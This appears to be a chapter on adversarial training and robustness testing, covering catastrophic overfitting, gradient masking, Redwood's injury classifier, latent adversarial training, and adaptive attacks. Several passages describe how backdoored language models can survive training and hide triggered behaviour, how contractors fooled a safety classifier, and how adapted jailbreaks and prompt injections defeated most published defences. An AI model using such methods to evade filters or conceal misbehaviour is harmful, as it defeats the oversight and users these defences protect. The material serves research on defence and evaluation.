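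Passing a request to an older, weaker model inconveniences the user less than refusing it, since she still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). These classifiers check everything that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 read, including files and search results, so a user can lose access to the stronger model because of text she didn't write.

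## Why does adversarial training need attacks that succeed?

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a model and correcting the mistakes that the attack exposes. If the attack exposes none, the training has nothing to correct. A defender therefore has some reason to want her model to be easy to attack while she is still training it. The argument has three premises:

1. Training corrects the failures that the attack finds, and others that closely resemble them, but no more.
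2. If a model's failures are easy to find, the same effort turns up more of them.
3. The model is able to learn the right answers from these examples.

If all three hold, a model that is easy to attack during training ends up with a stronger defence. A model is "easy to attack" in this sense if its failures are easy to find, however many there are. This is no reason to leave the finished model easy to attack.

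A line of algebra shows what can go wrong. For a given image, let $M$ be the highest loss that any permitted change can cause, and let $A$ be the loss that the training attack reaches. The attack may fall short of the worst change by some gap $G$, so

$$A = M - G.$$

The defender wants $M$ to be low, but training only measures $A$. Training can lower $A$ by lowering $M$, which makes the model more robust, or by raising $G$, which only makes the attack weaker.

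### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with the one-step fast gradient sign method is much cheaper than training with PGD. One epoch (a pass through the training data) costs about as much as two epochs of ordinary training. But researchers who trained networks this way often found that PGD still defeated them. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, traced these disappointments to a collapse they call catastrophic overfitting:

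1. Training starts well, and the network becomes reasonably robust, even to PGD.
2. The one-step attack starts at the original image and moves almost every pixel value by the full budget, say 8 levels up or down. The network therefore never trains on changes of 3 or 5 levels.
3. The network learns to answer correctly at the full-budget changes without learning to do so in between.
4. Within a couple of epochs, its accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on the training images. It still does well against the one-step attack.

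An example with a single pixel value shows how a network can be right at both ends of a range and wrong in the middle. Let $t$ be the change to the value, with a budget of 8 levels, and suppose the network answers correctly whenever the score

$$s(t) = 1 - t + \tfrac{t^2}{8}$$

is positive. At the original value the score is 1, and it falls as $t$ rises, so the one-step attack raises the value by 8. The score there is 1 again. The attack has failed, and the training has nothing to correct. A search in steps of 2 levels reaches a score of −0.5 at $t = 2$ and −1 at $t = 4$. In fact every change between about 1.2 and 6.8 levels fools this network.

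Wong and colleagues found that starting the single step from a random point within the budget usually prevented the collapse. In the example, a random start followed by a step of 8 levels lands on an input the network misclassifies about 35% of the time, so training has errors to correct. With a step of 16 levels, every start ends at one of the two limits, where the network is right, so the attack never succeeds.

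Their results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. They trained each network with a budget of 8 levels and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels, from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
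| One step of 8 levels, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10 levels, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16 levels, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven steps (PGD) | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The network with the highest clean accuracy in the table has no robustness, but anyone who tested it only with the one-step attack would have thought its training had succeeded. The collapse is easy to detect. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against this attack suddenly dropped.

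They concluded that defenders don't need strong attacks during training, which seems to contradict the argument above. Their MNIST evidence is very good. They calculated the exact robust accuracy of small networks at a budget of 0.1 and got 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. On CIFAR-10, though, PGD training gave 4.6 points more robust accuracy than the best one-step method, but took more than five times as long. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found a larger difference at a budget of 16 levels, with 22.24% robust accuracy for one-step training with a random start and 30.65% for ten-step training. A weak attack can be enough if it keeps succeeding during training, but a stronger one often still helps.

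Researchers disagree about why the random start works. Wong and colleagues think the training needs examples from the whole range of permitted changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* points out that a random start also makes the changes smaller on average, and the gradient predicts the loss better for smaller changes. The one-pixel example fits both explanations, because a change that lands in the middle of the range is also smaller than one at the edge.

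*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested whether the random start was necessary by leaving it out and running a few batches of PGD training whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while a network trained with the random start alone collapsed for good after about 15,000 batches. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that a random start merely delayed the collapse, from the 20th epoch to the 70th. The ability to return to an attack that works seems to be what matters.

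*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) provides the most direct support for the argument. It found that the attack's success rate during fast adversarial training was directly related to the network's robustness. But this is only a correlation, and a collapse lowers both numbers, so it doesn't prove that making a healthy network easier to attack would make it more robust.

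### How the training attack loses its strength

Three years before the work on catastrophic overfitting, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* why one-step training can go wrong. They showed that its objective has two kinds of solution: one in which no permitted change causes a high loss, and a "degenerate" one in which the loss bends so sharply around each image that a single gradient approximates it poorly. In the notation above, both give the same low $A$, the first because $M$ is low and the second because $G$ is high. They compare the degenerate solution to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer never intended.

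They found signs of this in Inception v3, an ImageNet network that Kurakin and others had hardened with a one-step attack in an earlier study. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss of a many-step attack on an ordinary version of the network, but 7% on the hardened version. The gradient was larger in the hardened network than in the ordinary one, but it no longer pointed towards the damaging changes.

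The one-step attack made the hardened network misclassify 26.6% of images when the attacker had full access to it. When Tramèr and colleagues prepared the same attack on four other networks and transferred it, the error rate was 35% to 36%. An attacker with less access did better, which is a typical result of gradient masking.

The training had made the attack produce weaker images, even against a different network. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the images prepared on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those prepared on the hardened version. This suggests that the hardened network had not simply memorised what the attack's images look like.

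One remedy is to take some of the training attacks from other, fixed networks, so that the network in training can't lower its loss by weakening them. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers had no access to the weights. The method is a defence against such black-box attacks, and its theoretical guarantee covers future attackers only if they are not much stronger on average than those used in training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) instead keeps the one-step attack and adds penalties to the loss, and reports robustness against many-step attacks as well.

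A saboteur can also weaken the training attack by tampering with the data. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) analyses this in a variant of Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the weak features are centred 0.03 to the correct side of zero and the budget is 0.06.

1. The saboteur shifts every feature of the training data by 0.06 towards the *correct* label. The weak features now centre 0.09 to the correct side.
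2. The training attack pushes them back by its full budget of 0.06. They still lean the right way, by 0.03, so the attack exposes no weakness and the classifier learns to rely on them.
3. Real inputs have not had the extra help, so an attacker with the same budget can still reverse their weak features, and the classifier fails.

With enough weak features and little random variation, the resulting classifier's robust accuracy is under 1%, even though the training followed the standard recipe. A shift towards the wrong label looks more hostile but doesn't cause this failure, because the training attack then succeeds and the classifier learns to ignore the weak features.

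The defender can recover by training with a larger budget. In this example she needs 0.09, enough to cancel the lean of the weak features. Tao and colleagues prove that twice the saboteur's budget is enough for any data. If the saboteur moved an image by at most $\varepsilon$, everything within $\varepsilon$ of the original lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the altered version, so the larger training attack covers it. In their experiments, about 1.5 to 1.75 times the saboteur's budget worked best. Their analysis mostly assumes that the saboteur can alter the whole training set, as an organisation could before releasing its own data.

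### Helping people find failures

No formula gives the worst change to a piece of text, and often only a person can judge whether the model has failed. Finding failures therefore takes paid human time, so a tool that speeds up attacks provides more training examples for the same money.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built such a tool at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their system had to add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without introducing an injury to any character. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any that seemed injurious. They called an injurious sentence that passed the classifier a "catastrophe". They chose this harmless task as a stand-in for tasks in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

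Contractors attacked the classifier by writing injurious text that it rated as safe. The researchers then trained it on adversarial examples in three rounds. The first round added 1,492 hand-written examples, the second added 12,514 automatic paraphrases of such examples, and the third added 4,904 examples that contractors wrote with a software tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each one lowered the score. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary example for each adversarial one they added.

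| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. A hundred hours of work against the original classifier would produce about 460 failures with the tool and 300 without it. The experiment supports the premise that easier attacks turn up more failures. But it didn't compare classifiers trained on equal hours of work with and without the tool, so it doesn't show how much the tool improved the final defence.

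The classifier became more robust without getting noticeably worse on ordinary text. On 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 were injurious, the classifiers from before and after adversarial training each missed two injuries. The share of harmless examples wrongly rejected was 25.5% before the training and 24.5% after. This high rate was acceptable because the system could propose another sentence, and people judged the filtered stories to be almost as good as the unfiltered ones. It would not suit a product that has to answer a particular request.

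The project's goal was a system with no detectable failures, and a doubling falls far short of that. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published later in 2022, called the tone of the original announcement too positive. In about 40 minutes, one researcher used the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass.

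The follow-up also found that the classifier had barely learned from its adversarial examples, even though the attacks that produced them had succeeded. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it rated more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples as safe, although most of them described injuries. Redwood Research blamed the model's small size and the small number of examples.

The contractors' incentives were another weakness. The instructions told them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and most wrote borderline cases, such as a passing hint that someone had died the day before. Unsurprisingly, training on these hints left blatant failures in place. The researchers also retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could repeat a trick that worked instead of looking for new ones. *Takeaways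 from our robust injury classifier project* still describes strong attack tools as a prerequisite for adversarial training. Its evidence suggests that the severity and variety of successful attacks matter more than their number.

### Attacking a model from the inside

An attacker who can change only a language model's input has to search a huge set of possible texts. If a backdoor's trigger is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{18}$ candidates, and the attacker may be unable to tell when a guess is close. But the trigger can only work by changing some of the model's internal activations, and an attacker with the weights can change those directly.

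Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use this to make the training attack easier. Split a model into its early layers $f$, which turn an input $x$ into a list of internal signals, and its later layers $g$, which turn those signals into an output. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises $L(g(f(x + \delta)), y)$. Latent adversarial training moves the change inside the model and maximises

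$$L(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y).$$

The rest of the procedure stays the same. Internal signals vary continuously, so gradients can guide the search even when the input is text. The attack also has more freedom than any real attacker, because it can set the signals to values that no input could produce. Training may therefore spend effort on failures that could never occur, but it may also correct real ones without anyone finding the input that causes them. The researchers use this unrealistic attack to prepare for realistic ones that nobody has foreseen, not because they expect attackers to have access to the signals.

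To test this, they planted eight backdoors in each model and then trained it further on clean data, which had no triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training (which, for text, attacks the numbers that represent each word) and with training that makes random changes to the internal signals. Each method produced many versions of the model, so they took each method's best combinations of clean performance and robustness and compared the areas under the resulting curves.

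On ImageNet, latent adversarial training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both against 18 kinds of attack absent from training and against backdoors triggered by a patch. The advantage was only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features of a photograph. On Redwood's injury classification task, the advantage was about 1% against both human-written attacks and backdoors.

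Latent training removed backdoors from Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, better than ordinary adversarial training did when both used one set of conversations, but worse when both used another. The backdoors were the same in both cases.

Training with random changes of the same size usually worked less well than training with latent attacks. This supports the claim that training benefits from changes that cause failures, not from disturbance in general. But the comparison with ordinary adversarial training somewhat favours the new method, because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept the one with the best results. They acknowledge that their method is less predictable, needs more tuning, and has no principled way to choose the size of the change. They also didn't test it against jailbreaks.

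Their attack only tries to raise the loss. They suggested that a later version could target particular harmful outputs and train the model never to produce them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a version that directs the internal changes at specific harmful behaviours. A targeted version needs a list of behaviours to prevent, so it partly gives up the original aim of correcting failures that nobody has named, but it still doesn't need the prompts that would cause those behaviours.

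### Does training leave only the invisible failures?

Some alignment researchers object that if developers correct every failure they can find, the only ones left are those they can't find. This claim about what remains is nearly true by definition. Suppose a model has 1,000 failures and the training attack can find 900 of them. Training that corrects all 900 leaves 100. The model is much safer, but the same attack now finds nothing, and a developer who relies on it will believe that the model has no failures.

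The objection becomes more serious if training also creates failures. If training had added 300 failures that the attack can't find, the developer's test results would be the same. Catastrophic overfitting shows that something like this can happen, since the network resists the one-step attack used in training but has no robustness to stronger attacks. A stronger attack exposes this problem in minutes, but a developer doesn't always have one.

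Evidence from other cases is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues took the texts that had fooled their final classifier and tried them on earlier versions. Most fooled those too, so the remaining failures were mostly old ones. But the texts came from the same tool, so the test is little evidence about other kinds of failure. Casper and colleagues tested their ImageNet network against 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack. Most versions that had gone through ordinary adversarial training withstood these attacks less well than the network had before, though an earlier study of the same attacks had found that such training could help.

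Redwood's researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples, which would make it no safer on text without those signs. They proposed more rounds of attack. Once the classifier catches every example that looks adversarial, contractors have to write failures that look like ordinary text, and the classifier can catch those only by recognising the injuries. This works only if the attackers keep succeeding, because if they stop too early, the classifier will have learned only the telltale signs.

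Backdoors are the hardest case, because the failure may appear only with a trigger that the developer doesn't know. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that deceptive backdoors in language models could survive adversarial training, which sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and hide the behaviour. For example, suppose a model misbehaves whenever a text contains at least two of three trigger words. If an attack finds texts with two of the words and training corrects the model's behaviour on those, the model may then misbehave only when all three are present. The backdoor would still work for whoever planted it but be harder for others to find.

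Casper and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama-2-7B-chat. With some settings and stopping times, further training without the triggers made the planted backdoors more entrenched. This happened with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training and random changes to the model's internal signals, so attacks on the model can't be the whole cause. In other runs the same methods weakened the backdoors, and a developer who didn't know the triggers would have had no direct way to tell which had happened. The backdoors only made the model print nonsense strings, a much simpler behaviour than deception.

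## Why can a model that resists attack be hard to test?

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, since anyone can run the altered input and see the wrong answer. A failed attack proves much less. The model may have no weakness within the threat model, or the attack may have been too weak to find one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this as an asymmetry: an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while its developer has to show that no attack works. (An auditor who looks for hidden aims in a model has the same problem.)

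A failed attack is stronger evidence that a model is sound when the attack is better at finding weaknesses. Suppose that 100 of 200 models are weak, and that an attack succeeds on 90% of the weak ones. It fails on the other 10 weak models and on all 100 sound ones, so a model that survives has a 10 in 110 chance of being weak, or 9%. If the attack succeeds on only 30% of the weak models, 70 of them survive alongside the 100 sound ones, and the chance that a survivor is weak is 41%, compared with 50% before the test.

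Running more attacks helps only if they fail for different reasons. If a model has a 50% chance of having a weakness, and five independent attacks that each find 30% of weaknesses all fail, that chance falls to 14%. If the five are variants of one attack and always fail together, it falls only to 41%, the same as after a single failed attack.

### How a model can hide its gradients

The linear classifier described earlier shows how an attack can fail on a model that is easy to fool. Its score for one image was 0.6, which means "cat", and changing every entry by 5 levels out of 255 was enough to flip the label. Now suppose the developer passes the score $s$ through a step function,

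$$h(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the classifier outputs "cat" when the result is 1. Every input keeps its old label, so every adversarial example still works. But the step function is flat on both sides of zero, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist.

PGD follows the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so the attack never leaves its starting point. A random start within 5 levels barely changes the score, so PGD finds no adversarial example and the image appears safe. PGD would almost certainly find none at 50 levels either, although a change of 5 levels is enough to fool the classifier.

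This is gradient masking in its simplest form. A smooth function can have the same effect. The function $1/(1+e^{-1000s})$ has a nonzero slope everywhere, but at $s = 0.6$ the slope is less than $10^{-257}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. A developer can therefore truthfully call a defence differentiable even though it gives no usable gradient.

Someone who knows about the step function can compute the gradient of the original score instead, then check the altered image against the full classifier. The step function makes the classifier harder to test correctly without making it more robust.

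Athalye and colleagues looked for this problem in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attack, though without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some of these had missing or incorrect gradients. Others added randomness, so a gradient computed for one random draw was unreliable for the next, or used such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or grew out of control. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their claims.

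One of the seven defenses, thermometer encoding, used a real step function. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 50% with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added, both at a budget of about 8 pixel levels. Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding made the trained network less robust, because the masking had weakened the attack used to generate its training examples.

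The original evaluation contained a clue. Adversarial examples prepared on a different model had lowered the combined defence's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had left it at 80%. As with the hardened Inception v3, the attacker with less access did better. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.
- Random changes find failures that the gradient-based attack misses.
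- A larger budget does not help the attacker.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change.

They caution that these signs may not reveal every case.

### Why adaptive attacks can still be too weak

The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that running the best existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because those attacks were tuned against older defences. A developer should ask what could defeat this particular defence, try it, and assume that attackers know how the defence works. She may keep a secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but only if she can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

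By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, at least in part. In most cases accuracy fell to that of an undefended baseline model. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

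A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had been adapted to an earlier defence. Another was to give the attack the wrong objective. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious images, and the attack maximises the sum of two scores, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector. If the detector catches an image that scores 10 and 0, but an image that scores 3 and 3 gets past both parts, even a perfect search will return the first image because its total is higher.

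Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, before they knew whether they could break them, so their success against all thirteen does not come from reporting only the successes. They claim only that the evaluations did not support the claims made for the defences, not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

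Researchers kept making the same mistakes after these warnings. Sabre, a defence that filters images before a network classifies them, appeared at a top computer security conference in 2024. Its developers claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time at 8 levels, compared with 29% for the previous best defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed results that no correct evaluation could produce. On a set of speech recordings, the defended model was 83.6% accurate without an attack and 95.7% accurate under PGD. On images, it was still about 93% accurate when an attacker could change each pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any image grey.

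Sabre then went through four versions of its code:

1. The original code replaced the filter's gradient with a cruder estimate during the attack. When Carlini used the real gradient, robust accuracy fell to 0%.
2. The developers added a component that rounded pixel values and tried to give it a smooth gradient. A bug made that gradient point away from the adversarial examples. After a correction, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, although Carlini had to train the network himself because the developers had not released theirs.
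3. The next version rounded values to eight levels with no smoothing. The gradient was zero, as in the step-function example, and robust accuracy appeared to be 90%. It fell to 0% once the attack ignored the rounding when computing gradients.
4. The last version removed the rounding. PGD now *raised* accuracy to 100%, so Carlini ran it in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 4%.

In reply to an early draft of Carlini's criticism, Sabre's developers said they had considered only attacks that use gradients. They had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre to future work. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so a defence that withstands only gradient-based attacks does not withstand a white-box attacker. The developers had also tested Sabre with AutoAttack,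 so even a good standard set of attacks can fail to reveal masked gradients.

This history affects how we should judge new claims of robustness. If 90% of new defences have a serious weakness, instead of the 50% assumed earlier, then a defence still has a 47% chance of being weak after surviving an attack that would find 90% of such weaknesses. If the attack would find only 30% of them, the chance is 86%. The true share of weak defences is unknown, since critics tend to choose defences that make bold claims and adversarial training has repeatedly survived, but it is probably above 50%.

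### Planting failures to test the attack

These calculations need an estimate of how many weaknesses an attack would find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, obtain one by making the defended model attackable on purpose. For each test image, their procedure works as follows:

1. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer, which turns internal features into an answer.
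2. Generate random altered copies of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its limit.
3. Train a new last layer to answer "inner" for the original image and the inner copies, and "edge" for the copies at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the developer's original attack on the modified network and check whether it can change the answer from "inner" to "edge".

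The copies at the limit are within the budget and change the answer, so they are adversarial examples by construction, and an attack that finds no adversarial examples is too weak. Most of the network is unchanged, so anything in the unchanged layers that masks gradients in the real defence is likely to mask them in the test too.

The researchers also try random changes, using about as many queries as the attack. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. For defences with a detector, they run a second test in which the attack must produce an image that the detector *does* flag. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test but is unlikely to pass both.

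Zimmermann and colleagues applied the procedure to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, with a pass mark of 95%, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and the test led to attacks on the remaining two. For one of the two, the original attack found a planted failure for only 4% of images, because a programming error let part of the network change during the attack. Once the error was fixed and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The original attack on the other defence had ignored its detector, and a better attack reduced robust accuracy from 99% to under 12%.

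The original evaluation established little, because its attack found only 4% of the planted weaknesses. If the attack finds real weaknesses at the same rate, its failure would lower a 50% chance that the model has one to only 49%.

The two evaluations that wrongly passed show gaps in the test. In one, the attack tried to change whatever label the network predicted, even a wrong one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The modified network never makes a mistake on an unaltered image, so the test can't expose this flaw in the attack. In the other, random changes succeeded on more than 75% of images, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder.

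A sound evaluation might also fail the test. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because all thirteen original evaluations were flawed. Some indication comes from the thirteen improved attacks that broke the defences, four of which still failed the test. They were good enough to break their targets but probably not the strongest attacks possible.

Whoever runs the test also chooses its difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack passes, then comparing the attack's success with random changes. In one experiment, three attacks reduced a defence's robust accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks found fewer planted failures, while the strongest still found them all. A developer who chose an easy version could pass with any of the three. Even a pass at a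 sensible difficulty shows only that the attack finds planted failures, and natural ones may be harder to find.

### Test cases for attacks on language models

The same idea works for text if someone can find the answers in advance. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that the best automated attacks of the time rarely made Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, produce toxic words. One attack succeeded at most 8% of the time and another at most 1%. These low rates could mean either that the safety training had made Vicuna robust or that the attacks were weak.

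To find out, the researchers built test cases with known solutions for GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. They looked for pieces of text that GPT-2 almost always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, it nearly always writes "Obama". But if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it is likely to write a closing bracket instead. The researchers tried up to a million preceding texts for each piece and found continuations with a probability of about one in a million. They then tested whether each attack could find any preceding text that produced the rare continuation.

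| Method | Solved with the original length | Solved with ten times the length |
|---|---|---|
| Trying texts by brute force | 100% | 100% |
| Stronger automated attack (ARCA) | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| Weaker automated attack (GBDA) | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The stronger attack found only 11.1% of the solutions that were known to exist, so its failures against Vicuna were very weak evidence of robustness. If a model had a 50% chance of having a weakness, and the attack would find that weakness 11.1% of the time, a failed attack would lower the chance only to 47%.

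The researchers conjectured that better attacks would succeed against text-only chatbots. Some support came from tests on four models that also read images. Image attacks, where gradients can guide the search smoothly, worked every time on these models.

The test cases have their own limits. They came only from GPT-2, because brute force would have taken too much compute on larger models, and the continuations were harmless strings instead of forbidden answers. The researchers also note that the attacks had not been designed for a task this hard. Since brute force found every solution, the set contains no failures too rare for it to find. An attack could solve all of these cases and still miss such failures in a larger model.

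### Recent defences for language models

Attacks on language models have since improved, but many evaluations have not. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the model reads, such as an email, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests that used a fixed list of known attacks or a generic automated attack with little computing power.

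The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the most promising attack method for each defence and adapted it to that defence. Most defences failed more than 90% of the time. The defences tested included careful instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that depend on a secret. One model trained to resist prompt injection had let through 2% of a standard set of attacks, but it failed against 96% of the adapted ones. The most resistant filter failed 71% of the time. A defence that relied on a secret failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about the defence and 95% against one who knew its design.

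The researchers checked the successes by hand, so false alarms from automated judges don't explain the results. They caution against comparing the defences, because the tests differed. Attackers had plenty of computing power, so the results show whether each defence can be broken but not how much effort it takes, which the attack-cost measures described earlier address. The researchers acknowledge that filters remain useful against unsophisticated attackers.

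People were still the strongest attackers. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and on a selected set of tasks and defences they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the people because one person's success on a task counted for the whole group. But Nasr and colleagues found that automated methods could break most of the defences, so the earlier claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks seems too strong. The methods were general, although experts still had to choose and adjust them for each defence.

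The twelve defences did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which paid attackers had already tried to break for thousands of hours. Tests like this are closer to what Nasr and colleagues recommend. They deserve more weight than a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks, but they can't prove that no easy attack exists.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that testing has become harder since researchers moved from image classifiers to language models. Image tests have a correct label and a clear limit on how much an attacker can change the image, whereas a jailbreak can be any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Because text consists of separate tokens, gradients guide the search for attacks poorly, and people often find better attacks than software does. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team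 may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

Automated judges add a problem that better attacks can't solve. Suppose a judge detects 80% of harmful answers, and a developer uses a very similar model as a filter, which blocks every answer the judge would detect. If an attack makes the underlying model give 100 harmful answers, 20 get through the filter, but the judge detects none of them, so the measured success rate is 0%.

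The full title of Rando and colleagues' paper says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress" on language models, which is a stronger claim than the paper itself makes. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they see barely any improvement in security against the worst possible input. They also present the opposing view that the field looks less successful because it has moved from artificial problems to real ones. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because there are some answers a model never needs to give. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, so even the rule "never reveal this" is hard to define and test.

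They recommend separating two reasons for doing this research. A paper can usefully warn of a real danger even if "harmful" has no exact definition, but researchers who claim scientific progress should choose a narrow problem with exact rules so that others can check the claim.

### Proof instead of attack

With a robustness certificate, testers don't have to rely on an attack to find a model's errors. The linear classifier's certificate came from a formula. For a deep network, a program can calculate limits on what each layer could output for any permitted input, using the limits from one layer to calculate those for the next. If every output within the final limits gives the right label, no permitted change to the image can make the model misclassify it.

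The limits are often too loose. Suppose two parts of a network both compute $x$, and the output is the difference between them, which is always 0. If $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1 and the program tracks the two parts separately, it can only conclude that the output is between −2 and 2. Such errors accumulate over many layers, and the program may fail to certify an image that is safe. A failed proof is therefore as inconclusive as a failed attack. Counting only certified images can underestimate robust accuracy, while counting every image that survives the known attacks can overestimate it. If a network has certificates for 40% of test images and correctly classifies 60% under the best known attack, its robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

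Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, avoids tracking the layers. The network classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most common answer wins. A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. If the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the winning class receives a share $p$ of the votes, no change with a straight-line length below

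$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, below which a bell curve has a share $p$ of its area. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 99\%$, the certified distance is $0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$. The proof makes no use of gradients, so masking can't mislead it.

Estimating $p$ takes a lot of computation. If a network gives 1,000 noisy copies the same label, then $p$ is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is 0.62. Labeling 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation and, if the labels are again unanimous, increases the certified distance by about half, to 0.95.

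That distance is also small when expressed as a change per pixel. Changing all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a change of length 1.74. Even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a distance of only 0.95, which corresponds to 4.4 levels per entry. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same distance corresponds to about 0.6 of a level per entry. More noise would extend the distance, but $\sigma = 0.25$ already amounts to 64 levels, and the network makes more mistakes as the noise gets heavier.

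In 2022 Zimmermann and colleagues judged that certified defences had not yet matched the robustness of adversarial training. Part of that gap arises because certified tests count only inputs that are proven robust, while tests based on attacks count every input the attack fails to break. A certificate also doesn't help if the perturbation budget is large enough to change what the image shows, as happened with the certified MNIST network.

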